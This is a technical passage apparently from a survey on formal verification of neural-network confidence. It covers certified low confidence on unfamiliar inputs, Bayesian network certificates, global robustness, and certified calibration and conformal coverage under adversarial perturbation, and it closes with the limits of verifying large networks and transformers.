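These bounds are much better than simple bounds, but only the small Bayesian network has a guarantee better than guessing. For VGG-64, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, and the proof took a median of seven minutes per image. Because of the gap between the last two columns, it is unclear how good these detectors are under attack.

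The networks in these tests were not trained to be easy to verify. Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein have instead designed classifiers so that low confidence could be proved. Berrada and colleagues report that the group's 2020 method trains networks to be verifiable and fails to verify networks trained without this aim. An engineer who wants the stronger guarantee therefore has to retrain the network.

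Another way to get such a guarantee is to put the low confidence into the formula for the output. Suppose a small detector network gives the probability $q(x)$ that an input is familiar, and a separate classifier gives each of the $K$ classes a probability $s_k(x)$. The combined output is

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,s_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

No class can then have a probability above $q + (1-q)/K$. With ten classes, a proof that $q$ is at most 0.2 in some region also proves that the confidence there is at most 0.28, whatever the classifier outputs. The verifier only has to examine the small detector, so the classifier can be any size.

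The drawback is lower confidence on familiar images. If the detector gives one of them $q=0.9$ and the classifier gives its answer 0.99, the combined confidence is 0.90. The answer stays the same because the formula adds the same amount to every class. The detector also needs a safeguard far from the data, because if it is a ReLU network, $q$ can approach 1 there under Hein's theorem.

Each proof covers a region around a particular unfamiliar image, whatever the design. Nobody can list everything a network has not learned, so the proofs can't cover every unfamiliar image. For example, a guarantee for images of letters doesn't extend to photographs of birds.

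### Verifying a distribution over weights

For a Bayesian network, verification has to cover a range of weights as well as a range of inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties. *Probabilistic robustness* is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior has a safe output, such as the right class, for every input in the region. *Decision robustness* requires the average prediction over the posterior to be safe for every input in the region, which is possible even if some of the networks are unsafe.

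To bound the average confidence, they draw weights from the posterior and surround each draw with a box in which every weight can vary by a fixed amount. Interval bounds then give lower and upper limits on the confidence for all weights in the box and all inputs in the region. They add up these limits across the boxes, weighting each by its box's posterior probability. Weights outside the boxes count as confidence 0 for the lower limit and 1 for the upper one.

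Suppose three separate boxes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the lowest confidence in them is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The average confidence is at least

$$0.5\times0.9+0.3\times0.8+0.1\times0.6 = 0.75.$$

If the highest confidences in the three boxes are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, the average confidence is at most $0.86+0.10=0.96$, where the 0.10 allows for the weights outside the boxes.

Covering enough of the posterior becomes difficult as networks grow. With independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends three standard deviations on either side of each mean contains 99.7% of the probability for one weight, but only 7% for 1,000 weights and about two trillionths for 10,000. Extending the box to five standard deviations would raise the figure for 10,000 weights to 99%, but a wider box gives looser bounds on the output.

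A posterior with less spread is easier to verify. Wicker's group found consistently lower bounds for networks trained with Blundell's method than for those trained with two others, and suspects that the method's wider posterior is the reason. An approximation that understates its uncertainty could therefore get better certificates than a more accurate one. The proof would not reveal the understatement, because it takes the posterior as given.

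The difficulty disappears if the posterior is a finite list of sampled networks, as with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The verifier can bound each network at its exact weights and average the results. The same would work for a deep ensemble. But the verifier then has to process many networks to cover most of the probability.

Wicker's group reached these sizes:

- **Digits.** With ordinary training, the proved probability of robustness exceeded 0.7 for networks with one hidden layer, but only for changes of 0.001 per pixel value, and it fell in deeper networks. With a training objective designed for robustness, the bounds held up at changes of 0.03 until the network had three wide layers.
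- **Chest X-rays.** A four-layer convolutional network with robust training had useful bounds for images of up to 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 inputs. At 224 by 224, they could not prove any useful limit on its confidence.
- **Traffic signs.** For a three-layer network with three classes and 96% accuracy, bounds were useful for changes of up to about 0.001.

They also proved upper limits on confidence for unfamiliar images, and counted a posterior as provably uncertain on an image if the limit was below 0.8. Some posteriors were provably uncertain on random noise but not on more structured images, such as traffic signs from another country. Proofs on noise are therefore weak evidence about confidence on the unfamiliar images a car is likely to encounter.

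Berrada's method gives tighter bounds on the averaged answer but takes longer. For a Bayesian digit classifier with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, it certified 74.6% of test images instead of 60.2%, and the time per image rose from 16 seconds to about nine minutes. The method needs weights with a limited range, so Berrada's group cut off each Gaussian at three standard deviations. In a network with 100,000 weights, a typical draw from the original posterior has about 270 weights beyond that limit, so the verified network differs slightly from the trained one.

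### When the input itself is random

A worst-case bound doesn't show how often the confidence is low. The earlier one-input detector has confidence $\sigma(x-1)$ in "pedestrian" for $x$ above 1, where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. If sensor noise spreads $x$ evenly between 2.5 and 3.5, the lowest confidence is 0.82. An engineer may prefer to know that the confidence falls below 0.85 on 23% of readings.

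*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al., 2025) computes guaranteed limits on such percentages. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space. The method finds the part of each piece where the output is below a given value, integrates the probability density of the inputs over that part, and adds up the results. The total is exact if the density is piecewise polynomial. The method bounds any other continuous density above and below by piecewise polynomials, and a network with curved activations by two ReLU networks. Finer approximations bring the upper and lower limits as close together as desired.

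Simulation gives no such guarantee. In their experiments, estimates from large random samples fell outside the proved bounds in several places. But the number of linear pieces can grow like $w^{nL}$, where $w$ is the layer width, $n$ is the number of inputs and $L$ is the number of layers. For ten inputs and three layers of 50 neurons, that is about $10^{51}$. The network in their worked example has two inputs and 12 neurons, and their benchmarks are small tables of data on flowers, wines and diabetes patients rather than photographs.

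These percentages also depend on the assumed noise. Berrada's group bound the average confidence for a whole family of noise distributions, so they don't have to choose one. For a digit network with 9,972 neurons and noise of at most 0.04 per pixel value, treating the noise as adversarial guaranteed an AUC of at least 5.4% for detecting letters. Using the facts that the noise averages zero and that large values are rare raised this guarantee to 23.2%, which is still well below the 50% expected from guessing.

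### Every input above a threshold

The certificates discussed so far cover regions around chosen inputs. A *global* property covers every input, including those the network will receive in future. Plain robustness can't hold globally, because any network that assigns inputs to more than one class has a decision boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close.

Athavale and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2024. Confidence is usually low near a decision boundary, so they require robustness only for confident predictions. If the network's confidence at $x$ is above a threshold $\tau$, every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ must get the same answer as $x$. The follow-up, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026), adds a weaker condition that requires two nearby inputs to get the same answer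 only if both have a confidence above $\tau$.

Suppose a network recognises a dog with confidence 0.95, and changing a few pixels changes its answer to "cat" with confidence 0.6. For a threshold of 0.8, this violates the original condition but not the weaker one. The weaker condition is enough for a system that sends every answer with confidence below 0.8 to a person.

The proof that the conditions differ uses a network with one input $x$ and logits $x$ and 0. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when $x$ is above 1.1 or below −1.1, so confident inputs with different answers are at least about 2.2 apart. The weaker condition therefore holds for a distance of 1.5. The original condition fails because the confident input 1.1 and the input −0.4 are within 1.5 of each other and get different answers.

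The tool replaces the confidence threshold $\tau$ with a condition on the logits, that the leading logit exceeds every other by more than $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$, which is 2.2 for $\tau=0.9$. Every input with confidence above $\tau$ meets this condition, but with more than two classes, some inputs below $\tau$ can meet it too. With five classes, for example, a leading logit 2.2 above each of the other four gives a confidence of only 0.69. The tool therefore checks every input above the threshold and some below it. Its proofs remain valid, but it may fail to prove a property that holds for every input above the threshold.

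A global proof is much harder than a local one because it involves two inputs at once. If a verifier bounds a neuron between 0 and 1 for each input separately, those bounds still allow the neuron's two values to differ by as much as 1. The 2026 tool, TwoSafe, also carries a direct bound on the difference from layer to layer, and this bound stays small when the inputs are close. If the proof fails, TwoSafe splits the problem and tries again.

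The 2024 tool had reached networks with 15 ReLU units. The table gives a selection of TwoSafe's results, with a limit of two hours.

| Network | ReLU units | Inputs | $\epsilon$ | $\tau$ | Original condition | Weaker condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1 s | proved, 2 s |
| Particle detection | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timed out | proved, 58 s |
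| Particle detection | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 1 s | proved, 38 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timed out | proved, 115 min |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 3 min | proved, 2 min |
| Human activity from sensors | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1 s | proved, 11 s |
| Human activity from sensors | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
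| Human activity from sensors | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timed out | proved, 11 s |

A higher threshold usually makes the proof easier, because fewer inputs reach it. Network size is again a poor predictor of proof time. The activity network is the largest, but its proofs took seconds, perhaps because its training penalised large weights in a way known to help verification. The proofs for the aircraft network cover only part of its input range. The distances are also small, since 0.001 is a two-thousandth of the activity network's input range of −1 to 1.

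A high threshold can also make the property hold trivially. If an engineer divides all the logits by a large enough temperature, no input has a confidence above $\tau$, and both conditions hold automatically. The proof is therefore informative only if someone also measures how many real inputs have a confidence above $\tau$ and how many of those answers are right.

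## Proved bounds on calibration and coverage under attack

A certificate for one image limits how far its confidence can move, but not how far the confidences of a whole set of images can drift from the share of right answers. Suppose a detector gives ten frames a confidence of 0.80 and is right on eight of them, so its ECE is zero. A verifier then proves that no permitted change can move any of these confidences below 0.79 or above 0.81.

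With bins of width 0.2, an attacker can lower the confidence to 0.79 on the eight right answers and raise it to 0.81 on the two wrong ones. The right answers then fall in the bin below 0.8, where confidence and accuracy differ by 0.21, and the wrong answers fall in the bin above it, where they differ by 0.81. The ECE is $0.8\times0.21+0.2\times0.81=0.33$, although no confidence has moved by more than 0.01. The bins cause most of this jump, since the Brier score only rises from 0.160 to 0.167. Larger changes in confidence do damage that doesn't depend on the bins.

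### Attacks that leave accuracy unchanged

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) extended Galil and El-Yaniv's attacks on confidence. Each attack searches for a small change to an image that raises or lowers the log loss, computed against either the true label or the network's own answer, without changing that answer. The table gives the ECE in percent, with equal numbers of predictions in each bin, for a ResNet50 on ImageNet when the attack can change each pixel value by up to two brightness levels.

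| Effect of the attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lowers the probability of the true label | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raises the probability of the true label | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Lowers confidence in the network's answer | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raises confidence in the network's answer | 23.72 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training (training on attacked images) made the network much harder to disturb, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.03% even without an attack. The network was evidently underconfident, because an attack that raised its confidence almost eliminated this error.

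The attacks in the last two rows don't use the true labels, so they avoid the main practical obstacle to Galil and El-Yaniv's attack. Monitoring calibration as well as accuracy could reveal such attacks, but attackers could also exploit the monitoring. Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker could disturb the calibration of a lender's credit model just to make the lender take it out of service.

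### A certified Brier score

To rule out such attacks, Emde's group start from two certificates for each image: its label can't change, and its confidence stays between a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$. They get both from randomized smoothing. Let $z_n$ be the confidence and let $c_n$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their version of the Brier score uses only the confidence in the chosen answer:

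$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(c_n-z_n)^2.$$

A right answer contributes $(1-z_n)^2$, which is largest when the confidence is as low as possible. A wrong answer contributes $z_n^2$, which is largest when the confidence is as high as possible. Since the attack can't turn a right answer into a wrong one and each term depends on only one image, the worst total comes from the worst value of each term:

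$$\mathrm{BS} \le \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\Bigr).$$

For example, with three invented predictions:

| Prediction | Confidence | Certified range | Squared error | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.97 | 0.01 | $0.3^2=0.09$ |
| B, right | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.04 | $0.4^2=0.16$ |
| C, wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.36 | $0.8^2=0.64$ |
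| Average | | | 0.137 | 0.297 |

No attack within the certified region can push the score above 0.297. The true worst case may be lower, because an attacker may not be able to reach the ends of the ranges.

In Emde's tests, the worst-case Brier score at a radius of 0.25 was about double the unattacked score for networks smoothed with little noise. For networks smoothed with more noise, it was less than 50% higher, but their unattacked scores were worse. A bound on the Brier score also doesn't isolate calibration error, which is only one part of the score.

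### Why the worst ECE is harder to find

Errors in the same bin can cancel in the ECE, so the worst confidence for one prediction depends on the confidences of the others. With three equal bins, A and B start in the top bin and C starts in the middle one. The table compares the original confidences with those that maximise each measure.

| Confidences | A | B | C | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
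| Original | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.137 | 0.30 |
| Worst for the Brier score | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.297 | 0.30 |
| Worst for the ECE | 0.70 | 0.67 | just under 0.67 | 0.215 | 0.43 |

Moving the confidences to the values that give the worst Brier score leaves the ECE at 0.30, because C's overconfidence now offsets A's underconfidence in the same bin. The ECE is largest when both right answers are in one bin and the wrong answer is in another, even though this keeps the confidences of B and C away from the ends of their ranges.

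Emde and colleagues express the search as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable $a_{nm}$ is 1 if prediction $n$ falls in bin $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $z_{nm}$ is the confidence that the prediction would have in that bin. The program maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{n}a_{nm}\,(c_n-z_{nm})\Bigr|.$$

Each prediction must be in exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie in both that bin and its certified range. This leaves four assignments to compare for A, B and C, but $2^{2000}$ for 2,000 predictions that can each fall in two bins.

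The solver, called ADMM, therefore starts with every prediction spread evenly over all the bins. It adjusts the assignments and the confidences in turn, and gradually increases the penalty for breaking a constraint until nearly all the $a_{nm}$ are 0 or 1. For 7,000 predictions and 15 bins this takes less than two minutes. ADMM finds a permitted set of confidences but doesn't prove that no other permitted set would give a higher ECE. The result is therefore an approximation rather than a strict upper bound, so Emde's group call it the *approximate certified calibration error*. ADMM found errors up to about 20 percentage points higher than gradient ascent on a smoothed ECE did, so using gradient ascent alone would have made the networks look much safer.

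The certified Brier score puts a strict upper limit on the ECE, which can be compared with ADMM's approximation of the worst case. The ECE can't exceed the average difference between confidence and correctness, which can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. At radius 1.0, one of the CIFAR-10 networks had a certified Brier score of 0.465, so its ECE could be at most 68.2%. ADMM found an ECE of 64.6%, close to that limit. At radius 0.05, the limit for the same network was 50.9% and ADMM found 22.3%, so it is much less clear how close the approximation was to the worst case.

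### Training for certified calibration

Emde's group also trained networks on attacks designed to maximise the calibration error. They took networks already trained with Salman's method for smoothed classifiers and trained them on these attacks for ten more epochs, or passes through the training data. As a control, they continued Salman's training for the same number of epochs. The table gives the lowest approximate certified error, in percent, among CIFAR-10 networks within 3 points of the best certified accuracy.

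| Radius | Certified accuracy | Salman's training | Salman's training, continued | Calibration attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83 to 86 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.20 | 74 to 78 | 27.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| 0.50 | 56 to 59 | 49.3 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| 1.00 | 35 to 38 | 56.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 |

Most of the improvement at radius 0.5 also came from training for longer. The new attacks made a clear difference only at radius 1.0, and on ImageNet they lowered the error by just one or two points.

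These figures exclude every image whose label the method couldn't certify, which at large radii is a big share of the test set. Even on the remaining images, a worst-case error of 47% is too high for anyone who needs to know whether a network with 0.9 confidence is right nine times in ten. Emde and colleagues also found that certified accuracy and certified calibration conflict at large radii. They suggest that a large certified radius needs a wide margin between the top two classes, which can make a network overconfident.

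### How an attack breaks coverage

Prediction sets avoid the problem with bins, because each set either contains the true label or doesn't. But an attack on the new frame breaks the exchangeability that the conformal guarantee needs. If the true label is "pedestrian" and the network gives it probability 0.45, its score is 0.55, which is below the earlier threshold of 0.72, so the set contains it. If an attack lowers the probability to 0.25, the score rises to 0.75 and the set no longer contains the true label.

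Gendler and colleagues proposed the first repair in 2021. They replace each label's score with its average over noisy copies of the image, $\tilde s$. An attack of size $\epsilon$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(\tilde s)$ by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$, by Salman's bound, so they raise the threshold by that amount on the same scale. If the threshold for the average scores is 0.72 and $\sigma = 2\epsilon$, the new threshold is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.72)+0.5)=0.86$. The set then includes every label with an average probability of at least 0.14, instead of 0.28.

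Their proof treated the average as known, although in practice it is estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. Yan and colleagues corrected this in 2023 by allowing for the sampling error at both calibration and inference. The corrected method is valid, but its sets can be so large that they contain every label.

### Verification at calibration or at inference

Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace the noisy copies with a verifier's bounds on the network's output. An engineer can apply the verifier at either of two stages:

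- **At inference.** The threshold stays the same. For each label, the verifier finds a lower limit on its score over every image within $\epsilon$ of the one received, and the set includes the label if this limit is at or below the threshold. The original image is one of those images, so the limit for the true label is no higher than its original score. That score was at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%.
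- **At calibration.** The verifier finds an upper limit on each calibration example's score under attack, and the engineer computes the threshold from these limits. The worst-case scores of the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, so the new example's worst-case score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%. Its actual score after an attack is no higher than that.

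Loose bounds make the prediction sets larger but don't invalidate either proof. Verification at calibration adds no work at inference, but a new value of $\epsilon$ requires a new calibration. Verification at inference lets the user choose $\epsilon$ for each image but requires running the verifier every time.

Jeary and colleagues compared the methods on attacked images with a target coverage of 90%. Each cell gives the measured coverage and the average number of labels per set. The datasets have 10, 100 and 200 classes.

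| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.8% / 1.7 | 89.0% / 6.7 | 88.6% / 38.2 |
| Corrected smoothing | 100% / 10 | 100% / 100 | 100% / 200 |
| Corrected smoothing, transformed scores | 98.3% / 8.4 | 92.5% / 26.4 | 93.1% / 90.6 |
| Verification at inference | 98.6% / 4.5 | 97.1% / 22.5 | 95.8% / 72.5 |
| Verification at calibration | 99.5% / 5.0 | 98.3% / 23.7 | 96.5% / 77.8 |

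Corrected smoothing put every label in every prediction set, even with 1,024 noisy copies per image. Transforming the scores made the sets smaller, but their size then varied greatly with the data used to fit the transformation. Verification gave smaller and more stable sets.

The attacks in this comparison did little damage to ordinary conformal prediction. On CIFAR-10 their size was 0.03, or about a seventh of a brightness level per pixel value if spread evenly, and they lowered coverage only to 87.8%. Verification protected against that loss by more than doubling the size of the prediction sets, which raised coverage well above 90%. This suggests that the verifier's bounds were loose, although a stronger attack might have lowered ordinary coverage further.

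Attacks reduced coverage more when Jeary's group predicted numbers instead of labels. In a simulated game, ordinary intervals for an agent's total reward covered 74.5% of outcomes after an attack that changed each input by up to 0.04. The verified intervals covered 96.6% or 98.5%, depending on the stage at which verification was applied, but were about two-thirds to three-quarters wider than the ordinary ones.

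Computing the bounds took about 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network. Smoothing took 0.09 seconds per image on both. The TinyImageNet network was so large that Jeary's group used a faster verifier, which took 0.2 seconds but gave looser bounds.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A network designed to change slowly doesn't need a separate verification run. A function has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, constrain the weights so that each logit $f_y$ has a constant of 1. Their score for label $y$ is

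$$s(x,y) = 1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{f_y(x)-b}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is here the logistic function and $b$ and $T$ are fixed numbers. The logistic function's slope is never above 1/4, so an attack of size $\epsilon$ changes the score by at most $\epsilon/(4T)$. With $T=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, this is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.72 becomes 0.77. Since the correction is the same for every image, it makes no difference whether the engineer applies it at calibration or at inference.

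On ImageNet, with attacks of up to 0.02 and a 90% target, these sets contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average and covered 97.4% of images. Computing them took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS, a smoothing method with 1,024 noisy copies, took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels. Massena and colleagues could test CAS on only 500 images because it needs so much computation, but their own method gave similar results on a sample of that size. They couldn't run Jeary's method on ImageNet.

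A set of 111 labels is still of little use to someone who needs an answer. The comparison also uses different networks, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the bound from the benefit of training a more robust network. Massena's method covers only changes measured by Euclidean (L2) distance, and it needs a tight Lipschitz constant. Engineers usually can't get one for an existing network, and attention layers don't generally have one.

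For users who want small sets, Massena's group also offer an alternative that keeps the ordinary threshold and gives a proved lower bound on coverage under attack. On a separate set of labelled examples, they count how often the true label stays in the set under every change of size $\epsilon$, then allow for sampling error with a binomial bound like Clopper and Pearson's. If the true label stays in the set for 85% of 5,000 examples, coverage under any such attack is at least about 82%. The guarantee holds for all values of $\epsilon$ at once, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error over the draw of the examples. Massena and colleagues explain that two earlier bounds of this kind, including one by Gendler's group, were invalid because of a mistake similar to overfitting.

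### Coverage from one noisy copy

Later work also greatly reduced the computation that smoothing requires. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) applies Salman's bound to the coverage probability instead of to each score. The method adds noise once to every calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target.

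For one image, let $\beta$ be the probability, over the noise, that the set contains the true label. An attack of size $r$ can lower this probability to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta)-r/\sigma)$. This bound is convex in $\beta$, so its average over images is at least its value at the average $\beta$. To guarantee 90% coverage under attack, it is therefore enough to calibrate for coverage of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)+r/\sigma)$, which is 96.3% when $r=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.5$.

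The method needs one run of the network per image and works with any architecture, including transformers. Its sets are about as small as those of BinCP, an earlier smoothing method that needs at least 70 to 110 runs. But its guarantee is weaker. Earlier methods ensure that an attack can't remove a true label from a set that would otherwise contain it. This one guarantees coverage only on average over the random noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break that guarantee.

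Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, calibrate on attacked examples instead of using proved bounds. In their experiments, coverage changed steadily with the strength of the calibration attack, so an engineer could choose a strength that kept coverage near the target over a range of test attacks. Adversarial training made the prediction sets smaller. However, good coverage against the tested attacks doesn't guarantee good coverage against a more effective attack.

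### Joining the two kinds of proof

Robust conformal prediction combines verification, which accounts for every perturbation within a chosen region around an image, with sampling theory, which accounts for new images from the same distribution as the calibration images. Together they guarantee 90% coverage on new images even when an attacker changes each one within its region. The guarantee has the usual limits of conformal prediction, and it does not apply to changes outside the region.

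Emde's certificates contain only the verification argument, since they apply to a fixed set of labelled images. The sampling argument is easy to add for the Brier score, because each image's worst squared error lies between 0 and 1, and an image whose label can't be certified can count as 1. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality then limits the worst-case score on new images to at most 0.012 above the measured average, with 95% confidence. This argument doesn't apply directly to the ECE, which isn't an average of separate terms for each image. Emde and colleagues leave extending their results from the estimated ECE to the true ECE for future work.

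Sampling theory can also replace part of the verification. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) decide whether an answer is safe from attack with a rule that takes little compute, such as whether the confidence on one noisy copy of the image is high enough. They set the rule's threshold on unlabelled images so that, on average, for at most 5% of new images it approves an answer that an attack has changed.

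On ImageNet, with attacks of size 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs of the network per image. The quick rule approved 56% with 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label. Running the full certificate on the images that the rule rejected raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 runs. The 5% limit applies to all images, including those the rule rejects. With 56% approved, an attack could therefore have changed as many as 9% of the approved answers, and the user can't tell which.

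## What limits formal verification of confidence in large networks

The certificates for calibration and coverage under attack required labelled images as well as the network's weights, and were computed for fairly small image classifiers. More computing power would help certify larger networks but wouldn't remove the need for labels. Verifiers are also programs, and their bugs can invalidate a proof.

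### Why the weights cannot settle calibration

Suppose half of all frames contain an upright human shape, and a detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 on those frames and 0.2 on the rest. On an ordinary street, nine in ten of the upright shapes are people. On a shopping street, many are mannequins that the camera can't tell from people.

| Frames | Answer and confidence | Right on the ordinary street | Right on the shopping street |
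|---|---|---|---|
| Upright shape | "pedestrian", 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| No upright shape | "no pedestrian", 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.20 |

The detector has the same weights and receives the same frames on both streets. A verifier that uses only the weights and a set of inputs therefore returns the same result for both. Since the detector is calibrated on only one street, no such result can prove calibration.

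No classifier, however accurate, is calibrated on every possible data distribution, so a proof of calibration has to state which distribution it covers. For any classifier with $K$ classes, there is a possible distribution in which the correct label is always one that the classifier did not choose. Its accuracy on that distribution is zero, but its confidence is never below $1/K$, so its ECE is at least $1/K$.

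*SoK*, a review of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), makes the general point that nobody can verify a system without first stating what counts as correct. For calibration, that statement must include the probability of each label given the input, and engineers train a network largely because they can't write that probability down.

A specification can relate a network's outputs to each other, for example by requiring that confidence not rise as a picture gets blurrier. A verifier could check this without labels. But a network that always outputs 0.99 also meets this requirement, so a proof would rule out one kind of fault without showing that any confidence is right.

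### The size of the networks

VGG-16, the largest image classifier in the 2025 verification competition, has 138 million parameters, and the vision transformers there had at most 76,000. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and at least 2.3 million times as many as any of the transformers.

The difficulty of verification depends on the number of inputs that can vary as well as the number of parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for image generators, some containing vision transformers, with up to 68 million parameters. Each network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, then estimates the distance from its own picture. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 tasks, eight with proofs and 12 with counterexamples. But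 only five inputs vary in these tasks, compared with thousands in a photograph, so a verifier can cut the input space into small pieces.

Convolutional networks are also still difficult to verify. One of the competition's organisers ran $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN on 60,000 robustness tasks for six networks trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. About 5% of the tasks did not finish. The share was 6.6% for one CIFAR-10 network and 14.3% for a wider version of it.

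Verification tools are improving. On the CIFAR-100 ResNets, the winner solved 80% of tasks in 2026, up from 64.5% in 2025. But faster software alone may not be enough. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes a verifier up to 1.9 times as fast by reusing results from earlier, related problems. In the worst case, each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, so this speedup would not offset even one more.

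### Why attention is hard to bound

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size because of their *attention* layers, which let each word or image patch draw information from the others. For word $i$, the output is a weighted average

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

The layer computes the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the words, and $d$ is the number of entries in each of $q$ and $k$. When the words vary, both factors vary in each product in $s_{ij}$ and in $a_{ij}v_j$, so a verifier has to bound these products as well as the softmax.

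Suppose a word attends to three others with values 1, 0 and −1, and each score can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Each attention weight then lies between 0.16 and 0.58. If the verifier bounds the weights separately, it must allow an output as low as $0.16-0.58=-0.42$, although the true minimum is −0.36.

The exact minimum of the softmax-weighted average is easy to find when the values are fixed. Raising a word's score pulls the average towards that word's value. At the minimum, every word whose value is below the average therefore has its highest score, and every word whose value is above it has its lowest. A verifier can sort the $n$ words by value and try the $n-1$ places to divide them, instead of trying all $2^n$ combinations of extreme scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) uses exact optimisation over the softmax. In a transformer, the values depend on the same words as the scores, so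 bounding the two separately still loses information.

Other papers, including *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), seek tighter bounds by different methods. Designers can also simplify the network, as they did in the competition's small vision transformers by replacing layer normalization with batch normalization. Layer normalization divides by the spread of the current activations, which changes with the input. Batch normalization uses numbers fixed after training, so at prediction time it is a linear step that adds no looseness to the bounds.

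When a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the bound on the whole answer's probability also gets weaker with each token. If a verifier proves that each of 50 tokens has a probability of at least 0.9 given the ones before it, this only guarantees that the whole answer has a probability of at least $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Even the exact probability would be the probability that the model writes those words, not the probability that the answer is true.

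*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that exact solvers and bound propagation still apply only to small networks, but expresses optimism that verifiers will be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

### Why a small region does not capture meaning

A small numerical region is a reasonable test for photographs. Changing every pixel by one brightness level almost never changes what a picture shows, so the network's confidence should hardly change either.

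Text has no comparable rule. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" differ by one character, but the second dose is ten times the first. "The dose is a single 5 mg tablet" means nearly the same as "Take 5 mg" but shares few words with it. If a verifier proved that a model's confidence in "this dose is safe" stays the same when one character changes, the proof would reveal a fault in the model.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and a verifier can define a small region around those numbers. Because the vocabulary is finite, a small enough region contains no other text, so a proof for that region covers nothing else a user could type.

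The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, builds its regions from paraphrases instead. One of its two datasets is about recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. For each such question:

1. Programs generate variants by changing characters and words, and a language model rewrites the whole sentence.
2. Another network, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into an embedding, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers.
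3. The smallest box that contains all the variants becomes the input region.
4. The verifier tries to prove that a small classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box.

The proof covers only the last network. If a user's wording has an embedding outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to it. The box also contains far more than the paraphrases. Most of its $2^{30}$ (about a billion) corners probably correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample at one of those may be harmless. A sentence with a different meaning may also lie inside the box.

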